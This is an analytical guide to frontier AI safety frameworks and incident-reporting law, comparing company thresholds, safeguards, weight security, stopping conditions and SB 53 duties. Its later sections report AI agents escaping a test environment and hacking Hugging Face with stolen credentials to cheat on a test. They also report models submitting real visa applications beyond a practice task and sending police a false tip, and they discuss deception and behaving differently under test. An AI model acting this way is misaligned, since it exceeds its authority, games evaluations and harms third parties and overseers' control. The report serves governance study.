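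Other parts can wait for a second version, as long as the company is clearly under its limits. These include experiments with human participants, detailed safety cases, the first yearly audit, a timetable for reaching higher levels of security, and targets for how quickly the company fixes jailbreaks. For each of these, the company should name the event that ends the delay, rather than saying "in due course", so that outsiders can check whether it kept its promise. The start-up Magic, for example, promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models.

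The most basic fault is to leave the policy without an owner. METR's template has "[role/team]" in several places, and a company without a safety team can easily fill these in with "our safety team". If Beck has thirty employees, it should name its head of engineering and a deputy. Ideally, someone other than the person in charge of the release date would run the tests.

Another fault is a threshold that no test result could cross. Suppose Beck promises to act if a model "could independently cause a catastrophe". Nobody can run that test, so Beck will never have to act. A 95% limit has the same effect if flawed questions keep even the best models from scoring above 90%. Beck can catch this fault by checking whether any existing model would exceed each limit. If none would, it should add an earlier limit that some model has already passed.

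The last common fault is to copy promises from a much larger company. Beck can't defend its weights against government hackers, and it probably can't pay for thousands of hours of attempts to break its safeguards. If it promises these things anyway, it will break its policy as soon as a model needs them, and in a state where the policy has legal force, it may also face a penalty. Beck can keep a promise not to train a model that would need such protections until it has them.

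Beck should also find an outside evaluator before naming one in its policy, and agree on what access the evaluator will get. When SecureBio assessed an unreleased model, the model refused so many requests in one protein-design test that SecureBio could not take its analysis further. xAI avoided this problem in its cyber tests by giving outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without the usual restrictions. Beck could easily include the same arrangement in its first policy.

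## Setting thresholds, tests, safeguards and conditions for stopping

Once a company's models exceed the limits of a lighter starting tier, its policy has to connect a particular danger to a decision about release. Help with biological weapons is a good first example because most policies cover it in wording similar enough to compare.

### From a biological threat to a release decision

A threat description specifies an attacker, a weapon, and the obstacle the model would remove, which is usually a lack of expertise. A science graduate who wants to spread a known pathogen may lack the laboratory skill, while a well-funded team may have that skill but lack the rare specialist who could design something new. Anthropic and OpenAI set a separate threshold for each case. Magic and G42 cover both with one threshold, and Amazon's single threshold covers only the non-expert. The table gives Anthropic's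 thresholds from version 3.4 of its policy and OpenAI's from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The Google DeepMind and Microsoft entries follow the wording METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What the model's help is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces the world-leading specialist that a well-funded team would need for a new weapon, with results at least as bad as COVID-19 | For new weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
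| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved | For the lower threshold, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None in the version quoted | What they could do without generative AI |
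| Microsoft | "High": meaningfully helps a science graduate with a known threat, or an expert with a new one | "Critical": does the same for an expert and a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for someone with little skill | Not fixed, though a model that only repeats public information is at the "low" level |

The baseline in the last column affects whether a threshold stays fixed. If a company compares its model with whatever attackers can already get, the threshold rises every time a rival releases something stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic prevent this by comparing with what was available in a fixed year. Amazon counts only help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools", and those tools could include other companies' models.

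Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 1.5%, and the attack would kill 10,000 people. The added expected harm is 0.005 × 10,000, or 50 deaths a year. Testers can measure how much a model helps a volunteer in a laboratory, but they can only guess how many people would attempt an attack. So this threshold takes more judgement than one based on skill alone.

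Anthropic has also changed the attacker assumed in its higher threshold. In 2025 the threshold concerned state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to describe a team with millions of dollars and some recent graduates of leading PhD programmes, which it considers more realistic. It has dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from both of its thresholds.

Developers then test their models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. OpenAI describes a similar sequence in its legal framework. It sets threshold scores in advance for inexpensive automated tests, and if a model exceeds them, it brings in expert testers and more expensive outside evaluations before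 making an overall judgement. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had.

The companies then decide about release in different ways:

- OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, picks safeguards for each, and sets a level of effectiveness that each safeguard must reach. It doesn't release a model at its "high" level until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
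- Google DeepMind's staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards are good enough, and an internal governance body must accept it before release.
- Microsoft rates a model before adding safeguards, and the rating determines how strong the safeguards must be.
- Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it has now. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The company explains in a public risk report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

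All four decisions depend on a word such as "sufficiently" or "acceptable". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair and also applies to the other three companies. METR's example framework goes further by requiring that thousands of hours of attempts produce no universal jailbreak, which is a test others could see a company fail.

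### Cyber offence

Testers can measure cyber ability more directly than biological ability because they can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment. Some cyber thresholds are therefore quite concrete. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in what it costs a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. It also describes a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing power, has a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. Meta's thresholds cover models that can find and exploit, at much lower cost, flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. They also cover automated fraud, such as long-running romance and investment scams, if the losses would be large enough.

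Defenders need the same cyber skills as attackers. In 2025 Anthropic gave this as a reason why it might never need stronger safeguards for cyber abilities, so it promised to investigate those abilities without setting a threshold. Version 3.4 of its policy still has no cyber threshold, which is surprising because OpenAI had a model near its own top cyber threshold within a month of that version taking effect.

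OpenAI's critical threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. A company should write down the safeguards for its next threshold well before it expects to need them.

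### Automated AI research

Some companies set a threshold for models that automate AI research, because such models could speed up progress until safety work falls behind. This danger is hard to measure because it depends on the rate of progress. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

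Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If researchers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better methods each year, the yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Twice the normal speed is then a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before such help.

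In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall rate the same. Its reason is that the trend may well continue without accelerating. This is reasonable if runaway progress is the only concern, but models might then be doing most of the company's research without meeting the condition about acceleration. They could still meet the one about replacing staff. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

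OpenAI's critical threshold has an early and a late sign. The early sign is an AI research scientist that outperforms humans, and the late sign is models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The early sign is more useful for deciding when to act, because the acceleration would have been under way for months by the time OpenAI could confirm the late one. Microsoft sets its critical level at a model that fully automates AI research for a fraction of the cost of human labour.

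### Loss of control

Thresholds for biological risk depend on what a model can help someone do. Loss of control also depends on what the model is inclined to do and how much access it has. Anthropic's threshold for loss of control therefore applies when people rely heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive assets and can deceive well enough that it could plausibly carry out damaging sabotage. A company could cross this threshold without any further training, by giving an existing model more responsibility.

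Google DeepMind tried to describe the ability a model would need to undermine human control, and gave two illustrative levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and hides its actions well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At the second, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind merged this area with AI research in version 3.1 (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

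The second version of Meta's framework describes how two means of control could fail: Meta's ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. In one scenario, a model consistently behaves differently in tests than in use. Meta describes these failures instead of listing catastrophes because it doubts that anyone can foresee many of the catastrophes.

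Loss of control is also hard to test for. A model that can't make a pathogen will fail a biology test, and that failure is informative, but good behaviour in a control test may mean either that the model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and a newcomer would do better to follow that example than to invent a precise numerical threshold. The harm can also occur inside the company before release, so a policy that requires tests only before release would miss it.

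### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that they leave flexibility while the risks and tests are still poorly understood. But careful people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful uplift", and those who decide usually work for the company that wants to sell the model. The commentary on version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

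In the 2025 policy that METR quoted, xAI set numerical thresholds. It would deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test xAI had built with SecureBio. For loss of control, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

These limits have the advantage that anyone with access to the test could check whether xAI met them. But the first limit measures how often the model refuses, so xAI would learn little from it about what the model knows, or what a thief could get from the model after removing the refusals. It is also less strict than it looks. If a user rephrased one restricted question 20 times, and each version independently had a 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about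 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a skilled attacker also does better than rephrasing at random. The second limit would allow a model that lied 49% of the time.

Numerical limits also become outdated. Anthropic's 2023 policy had several, including a six-fold buffer in training compute before each threshold. Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science couldn't justify a precise figure. At the same time, it stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive, because it had decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't need them. By version 3.4, Anthropic was asking developers for "a strong argument" that a risk is contained, and it conceded that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good one. Each change had a sensible reason, but together they made it much harder for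 an outsider to show that the company had broken its policy.

A company can combine a threshold defined in words with a test score. Tarn, the hypothetical start-up, could define its threshold as help that would let a science graduate make a known weapon. It could then publish a score on a named laboratory test at which it must carry out a full assessment. A lower score wouldn't prove that a model was safe, and Tarn could still choose to assess it. But once a model reached the published score, nobody at Tarn could avoid the assessment by arguing about the meaning of "significant". OpenAI already sets such scores in advance, though it doesn't include them in the published descriptions of its tiers.

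### How hard to test and when

Every threshold depends on good elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1% training allowance in its first policy with a requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

Meta tries to find an upper bound on a model's capabilities, usually by testing a version without safety measures and with the software tools available in the planned deployment. This standard is suitable for a model that stays on Meta's servers, but less so if someone steals the weights or Meta publishes them, because other people can then add tools that Meta never considered.

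A company can schedule tests after a certain increase in compute, after a fixed number of months, or whenever a model is about to be used in a new way. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its fixed interval from three months to six because its teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

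OpenAI now tests models in stages, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model starts in a sealed research environment, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to customers, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI made these changes after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research environment.

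Testing by stage is the best of these schedules for a late adopter, with additional tests at fixed intervals for models that improve through better tools. It catches dangers that begin with internal use, and it is easy to follow because the company already knows when it gives its staff a new model.

### Safeguards on use

Most safeguards are meant to let ordinary customers use a model while denying help to the few who are dangerous. The last column of the table applies if the developer publishes the weights.

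| Safeguard | How it works | How it can fail | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Further training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | A user phrases the request differently | Anyone can train the refusals away |
| Filters | Separate programs check requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Disguised requests get through, and some harmless ones don't | Users run the model without them |
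| Verified users | The company checks who a customer is before allowing advanced uses | An approved customer misuses the model or loses the account to a thief | Nobody checks |
| Monitoring | People and software look for suspicious use, and the company bans accounts | The company may notice only after the user has the answer | The company can't see how people use it |
| Filtering the training data | The company removes hazardous material before training | A user supplies the missing knowledge in a prompt | The gap remains until someone retrains the model on that material |

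METR suggests in its example framework that a company could send dangerous-looking requests from unverified users to a weaker model. An ordinary user then loses little if a filter flags their request by mistake. Anthropic exempts some trusted customers from its filters, which it calls constitutional classifiers, presumably because people such as vaccine researchers have good reasons to ask dangerous-looking questions.

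Companies use several safeguards at once because none is reliable. If three independent safeguards each stopped 90% of harmful requests, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But real safeguards are not independent, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. A company should therefore measure how well its safeguards work together. Monitoring also uses computing power, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20%.

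### Protecting the weights

If someone steals a model, every safeguard on its use fails, although filtering the training data still gives some protection. Several companies describe their defences against theft using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, or levels based on it. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level is defined by the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop.

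| Level | Attackers | Where developers or METR call for it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No published policy uses it as the answer to a severe risk |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Google DeepMind, for biological, cyber and manipulation thresholds |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | METR's example framework, for biology, cyber and AI research; Google DeepMind, for models that substantially speed up AI research |
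| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Anthropic's advice to the whole industry on new biological weapons and automated research; Google DeepMind, for fully automated research |
| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | METR's template for pre-frontier developers, for automated research |

The Google DeepMind entries come from version 3.0. Version 3.1 introduced a stronger Security Level 2+, which the GovAI commentator considers one of its main improvements.

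METR and Google DeepMind thus asked for different levels of security against much the same biological threat. The disagreement is partly about how the harm would happen. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that biological misuse would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. This argument is weaker for the higher thresholds, where the threat is a single well-funded team that needs only one stolen copy.

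A newcomer's policy should name the attackers the company expects to stop, as well as a security level. xAI, for instance, said its security was sufficient against a motivated attacker who isn't backed by a state. An outside security firm could test that claim.

### Open-weight release

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't reverse the decision, and it can no longer use almost any of the safeguards in the table. If it later discovers a dangerous ability, it can only warn people, whereas with a hosted model it could add a filter the same day. Attackers also have as long as they like to retrain the model or connect it to better tools, so a test before release has to allow for later improvements.

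METR's example framework forbids open release of any model that reaches its biological tier. Meta has no such rule. Under the second version of its framework, it may deploy a high-risk model, whether open or closed, only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Since most safeguards disappear in an open release, applying this rule honestly should keep most high-risk models closed. But that depends on Meta's assessment each time, whereas anyone could see if a company broke METR's rule.

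Meta argues that openness has safety benefits because outside researchers can inspect a model thoroughly and find problems the company missed. This is true, and it is a good argument for publishing models well below the threshold. The argument is much weaker for a model near the threshold, because attackers would get the weights on the same day as the researchers.

A company can get some of the benefit by offering the model through its own servers first. It can watch for misuse for several months, give researchers deeper access, and then decide whether to release the weights. Meta will update its published report when a closed model becomes open, which fits this order. If Tarn wants to publish weights, it should first have testers remove the model's refusals and retrain it on biological data, because somebody will try this after release.

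### What the twelve policies contained in December 2025

METR's comparison of the twelve policies also shows which companies left out each part.

| Part of the policy | Number of policies | Companies whose policies lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Security for weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
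| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Safeguards are the easiest part to promise, because every company with a product already has some. Policies less often include the parts that could delay a product or reveal that it is more dangerous than the company hoped. The counts show only whether a policy addresses a subject at all, so Meta's detailed biological scenarios count the same as G42's two short descriptions of threats.

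Several companies have since changed the documents that METR counted. xAI replaced its policy with a legal framework. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside its critical ones. Meta no longer promises to "stop development", but it still has a condition for halting, since it will continue developing a model at the critical level only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Anthropic made the biggest change. It was one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but it now belongs in that group only with a qualification, because most of its conditions depend on its competitors.

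### Conditions for stopping

A developer can promise to hold back a release without promising to stop development. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the high capability level until it has adequate safeguards, but it can keep developing the model as long as its security is appropriate. At the critical level, it needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. The distinction makes sense because a model that could help a novice attacker is harmless while no novice can access it, but one that can break into well-defended systems by itself may be dangerous during training.

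OpenAI has stopped more than once. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra made stronger safeguards during training more urgent. By November it had paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases. So a leading company can pause when it wants to. But the written policy may not have caused these pauses, because an incident of that kind might have forced a pause even at a company with no policy.

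Conditions for stopping often contain short exceptions that are easy to miss. At its critical level, Meta will protect a model's weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could cite expense to justify weaker protection. A firm condition needs to specify which activities stop, who orders the stop, and what evidence would allow work to resume. If the evidence isn't specified, a company under pressure can resume as soon as someone senior feels reassured.

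Other exceptions depend on what competitors do, including one in METR's original 2023 proposal. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that it may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Google DeepMind recommended Security Level 4 for fully automated research but added that the whole field must adopt it. This is a softer version of the same exception, because it leaves open what Google DeepMind would do if the field declined.

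### Anthropic's change in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the clearest pledge of any company. In version 2.2 of its policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The pledge didn't depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0 replaced it with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally.

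Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to society comes from all developers together. If Anthropic kept its promise to pause while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

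An appendix sets out what remains of the pledge:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as long as necessary to do so |
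| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is as advanced as Anthropic. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing then, but it has made no commitment to do so. A single careless developer can also release Anthropic from its promise in the second row, because that promise applies only if every competitor has strong safety measures. Both promises to delay cover only a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that has crossed its threshold for automated research. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would trigger neither promise.

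Anthropic added some duties in exchange. If it decides to go ahead largely because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds little to existing risks.

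The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to restore the pledge. The strongest reason is that every other developer can make the same argument as Anthropic. If each developer stops only when all the others do, none stops, even though each may prefer that they all would. Conditional promises can still work if developers can verify one another's behaviour, but Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. An unconditional pledge by one leading company at least gives the others a definite commitment to match.

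Anthropic is right that a pledge is worth little if the company would abandon it under pressure, and it was better to say so beforehand than during a crisis. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge and added a last-resort exception like the escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal. The company would then have to stop unless it could justify continuing, whereas version 3.4 requires it to stop only in two unlikely situations.

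A late adopter has even less reason to copy these clauses. Anthropic's argument depends on Anthropic being among the leaders, because only then would its absence leave the frontier to less careful companies. If a company several months behind pauses for safety work, the leaders carry on as before and there is one fewer dangerous model.

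## Assigning responsibility, publishing and reporting

A published policy does little unless someone inside the company has the time and authority to carry it out. California leaves each company to decide how to arrange this.

### Who owns the policy

Anthropic gives much of the work to its responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy and decides on releases together with the chief executive. Under version 2.2 of the policy, staff could report possible breaches to this officer anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about any that created a material risk of catastrophe.

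OpenAI relies more on a committee. Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

With Anthropic's arrangement, everyone knows who is responsible for the policy. But the officer who approves a release may also receive the complaints about it, so an employee who thinks the officer broke the rules needs another way to report it. OpenAI separates the advisers from the decision-maker, which should leave a record when the chief executive overrules them. However, outsiders may not see that record, and the advisers can't block a release themselves. Tarn, the hypothetical start-up, could combine the two arrangements by appointing one officer, having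 a small committee give written advice before each release, and sending complaints about the officer to a named director.

Tarn will need a channel for complaints anyway once it becomes a large developer. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), staff who work on catastrophic risk must be able to report dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least quarterly, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

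### A year of duties in California

Suppose Tarn becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and releases a new model, Tarn-3, in June.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What Tarn must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Tarn becomes a large frontier developer | Have its framework on its website and in use |
| 31 March, then every three months | A quarter ends | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
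| 10 May | Tarn changes a capability threshold | Publish the new framework and its reasons by 9 June |
| 20 June | Tarn-3 goes on sale | Publish a transparency report by the time of release |
| 3 August | Tarn discovers a critical safety incident | Report it to the state by 18 August |
| 31 December | The year ends | Have reviewed the framework and updated it as appropriate |

The basic part of a transparency report is easy to write. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this can serve as the report.

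The summaries about internal use go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through an online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. Tarn may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that seldom assesses its internal use has little to send. Tarn should therefore commit in its framework to fixed schedules for both assessments and summaries.

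A company has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could follow weaker rules for a month before outsiders find out. It doesn't have to announce the change beyond posting the new text and its justification on its website. Anyone tracking a developer should save a copy of each version.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. A report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The company can amend the report later, so it can file before finishing its investigation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also use the portal, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

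### Different deadlines elsewhere

New York and Illinois allow much less time for incident reports, and the EU's Code of Practice sets the deadline according to the type of harm.

| Place | Incident reports | Other dates that differ from California's |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | A current disclosure statement on file before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model |
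| Illinois | 72 hours | A disclosure statement, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | An updated model report at least every six months for a company's most capable models |

Under the Code, the company follows its first incident report with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Three of the Code's deadlines match those in Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems.

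If Tarn discovers its August incident at noon on the 3rd, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on the 6th, twelve days before its report to California. It makes sense to send all three states one short notice within 72 hours. An imminent danger to life or a disruption of critical infrastructure needs a faster notice.

### Redactions and records

A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must explain any redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

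Trade secrecy is the ground for redaction most open to abuse, because a company could argue that its test methods or thresholds are commercially valuable. Outsiders can assess such a claim by comparing developers. If three companies publish the score that triggers stronger safeguards and a fourth redacts it as a trade secret, the fourth company's claim is weak.

The five-year rule applies only to information the company redacts. SB 53 doesn't specify which test logs or records of agents' actions a company must keep, although an investigator would need them after an accident. Tarn should keep them for at least five years as well.

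The public sees even less of what the state receives in confidence. Incident reports, summaries about internal use and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but those copies may leave out what companies claim are trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news organisation. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. These reports will show how many incidents there were, but probably not which developers had them.

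### Protection for whistleblowers

California forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true and must make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Journalists aren't among these recipients, even though Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend partly on the press.

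These protections are fairly strong for the employees they cover. In court, an employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, with a permanent notice at work or in writing every year.

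The definition of a covered employee is narrow, including only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". If Tarn has 400 employees and 15 do that work, the new rules don't cover the other 385. An engineer who maintains the servers could be the first to see a model copying files it shouldn't have, and still not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. In July 2025, the bill still protected contractors as well as employees, according to a California Assembly analysis.

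California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, so "illusion" is too strong a word. The server engineer could tell the authorities that Tarn had broken its own framework, since that violates SB 53. But the general law helps much less if the engineer sees something dangerous that breaks no rule.

### The 2026 incidents and the reporting threshold

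The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards because the environment was supposed to be isolated. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to look for secret information that would let them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

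In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reported that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack didn't qualify as the most obvious one because no one was physically injured.

| Kind of critical safety incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
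|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the known harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was reported hurt |
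| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the gap to a high bar, which only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised meet. That explains why the attack fell outside the first three rows. It must have fallen outside the fourth for another reason, because that row is the only one that doesn't require confirmed harm, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out.

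One possible reason is that the agents may not have deceived OpenAI when they broke out by exploiting a software flaw. The state could also doubt that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law's exception for tests is a weaker reason, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit this deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have designed this one to do that. A regulator who wanted the report could have made a reasonable case under the fourth row. But a company shouldn't have to guess how officials will interpret a word like "deceptive" when it has 15 days to report.

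New York has the same gap because its final act adopts California's definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Its shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside that definition. In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

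SB 53 is also slightly inconsistent about what counts as a critical safety incident. Under the whistleblower rules, a theft of model weights counts if it damages property, but under the reporting duty it counts only if it causes death or injury. An employee responsible for preventing a theft that damages only property can therefore be covered by the whistleblower rules, even though the company has no duty to report the theft.

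Two of Anthropic's incidents had even less chance of meeting the definition. In May and August 2026, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version failed to load. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if the tip had been a critical safety incident, the 15 days would have started in September. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report months after an event and still meet the deadline.

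### Proposals to widen reporting

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Their 18 November report recommends more incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends protecting contractors and former employees who act as whistleblowers. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of what companies would have to disclose. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. These proposals are not yet law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December,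 and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting".

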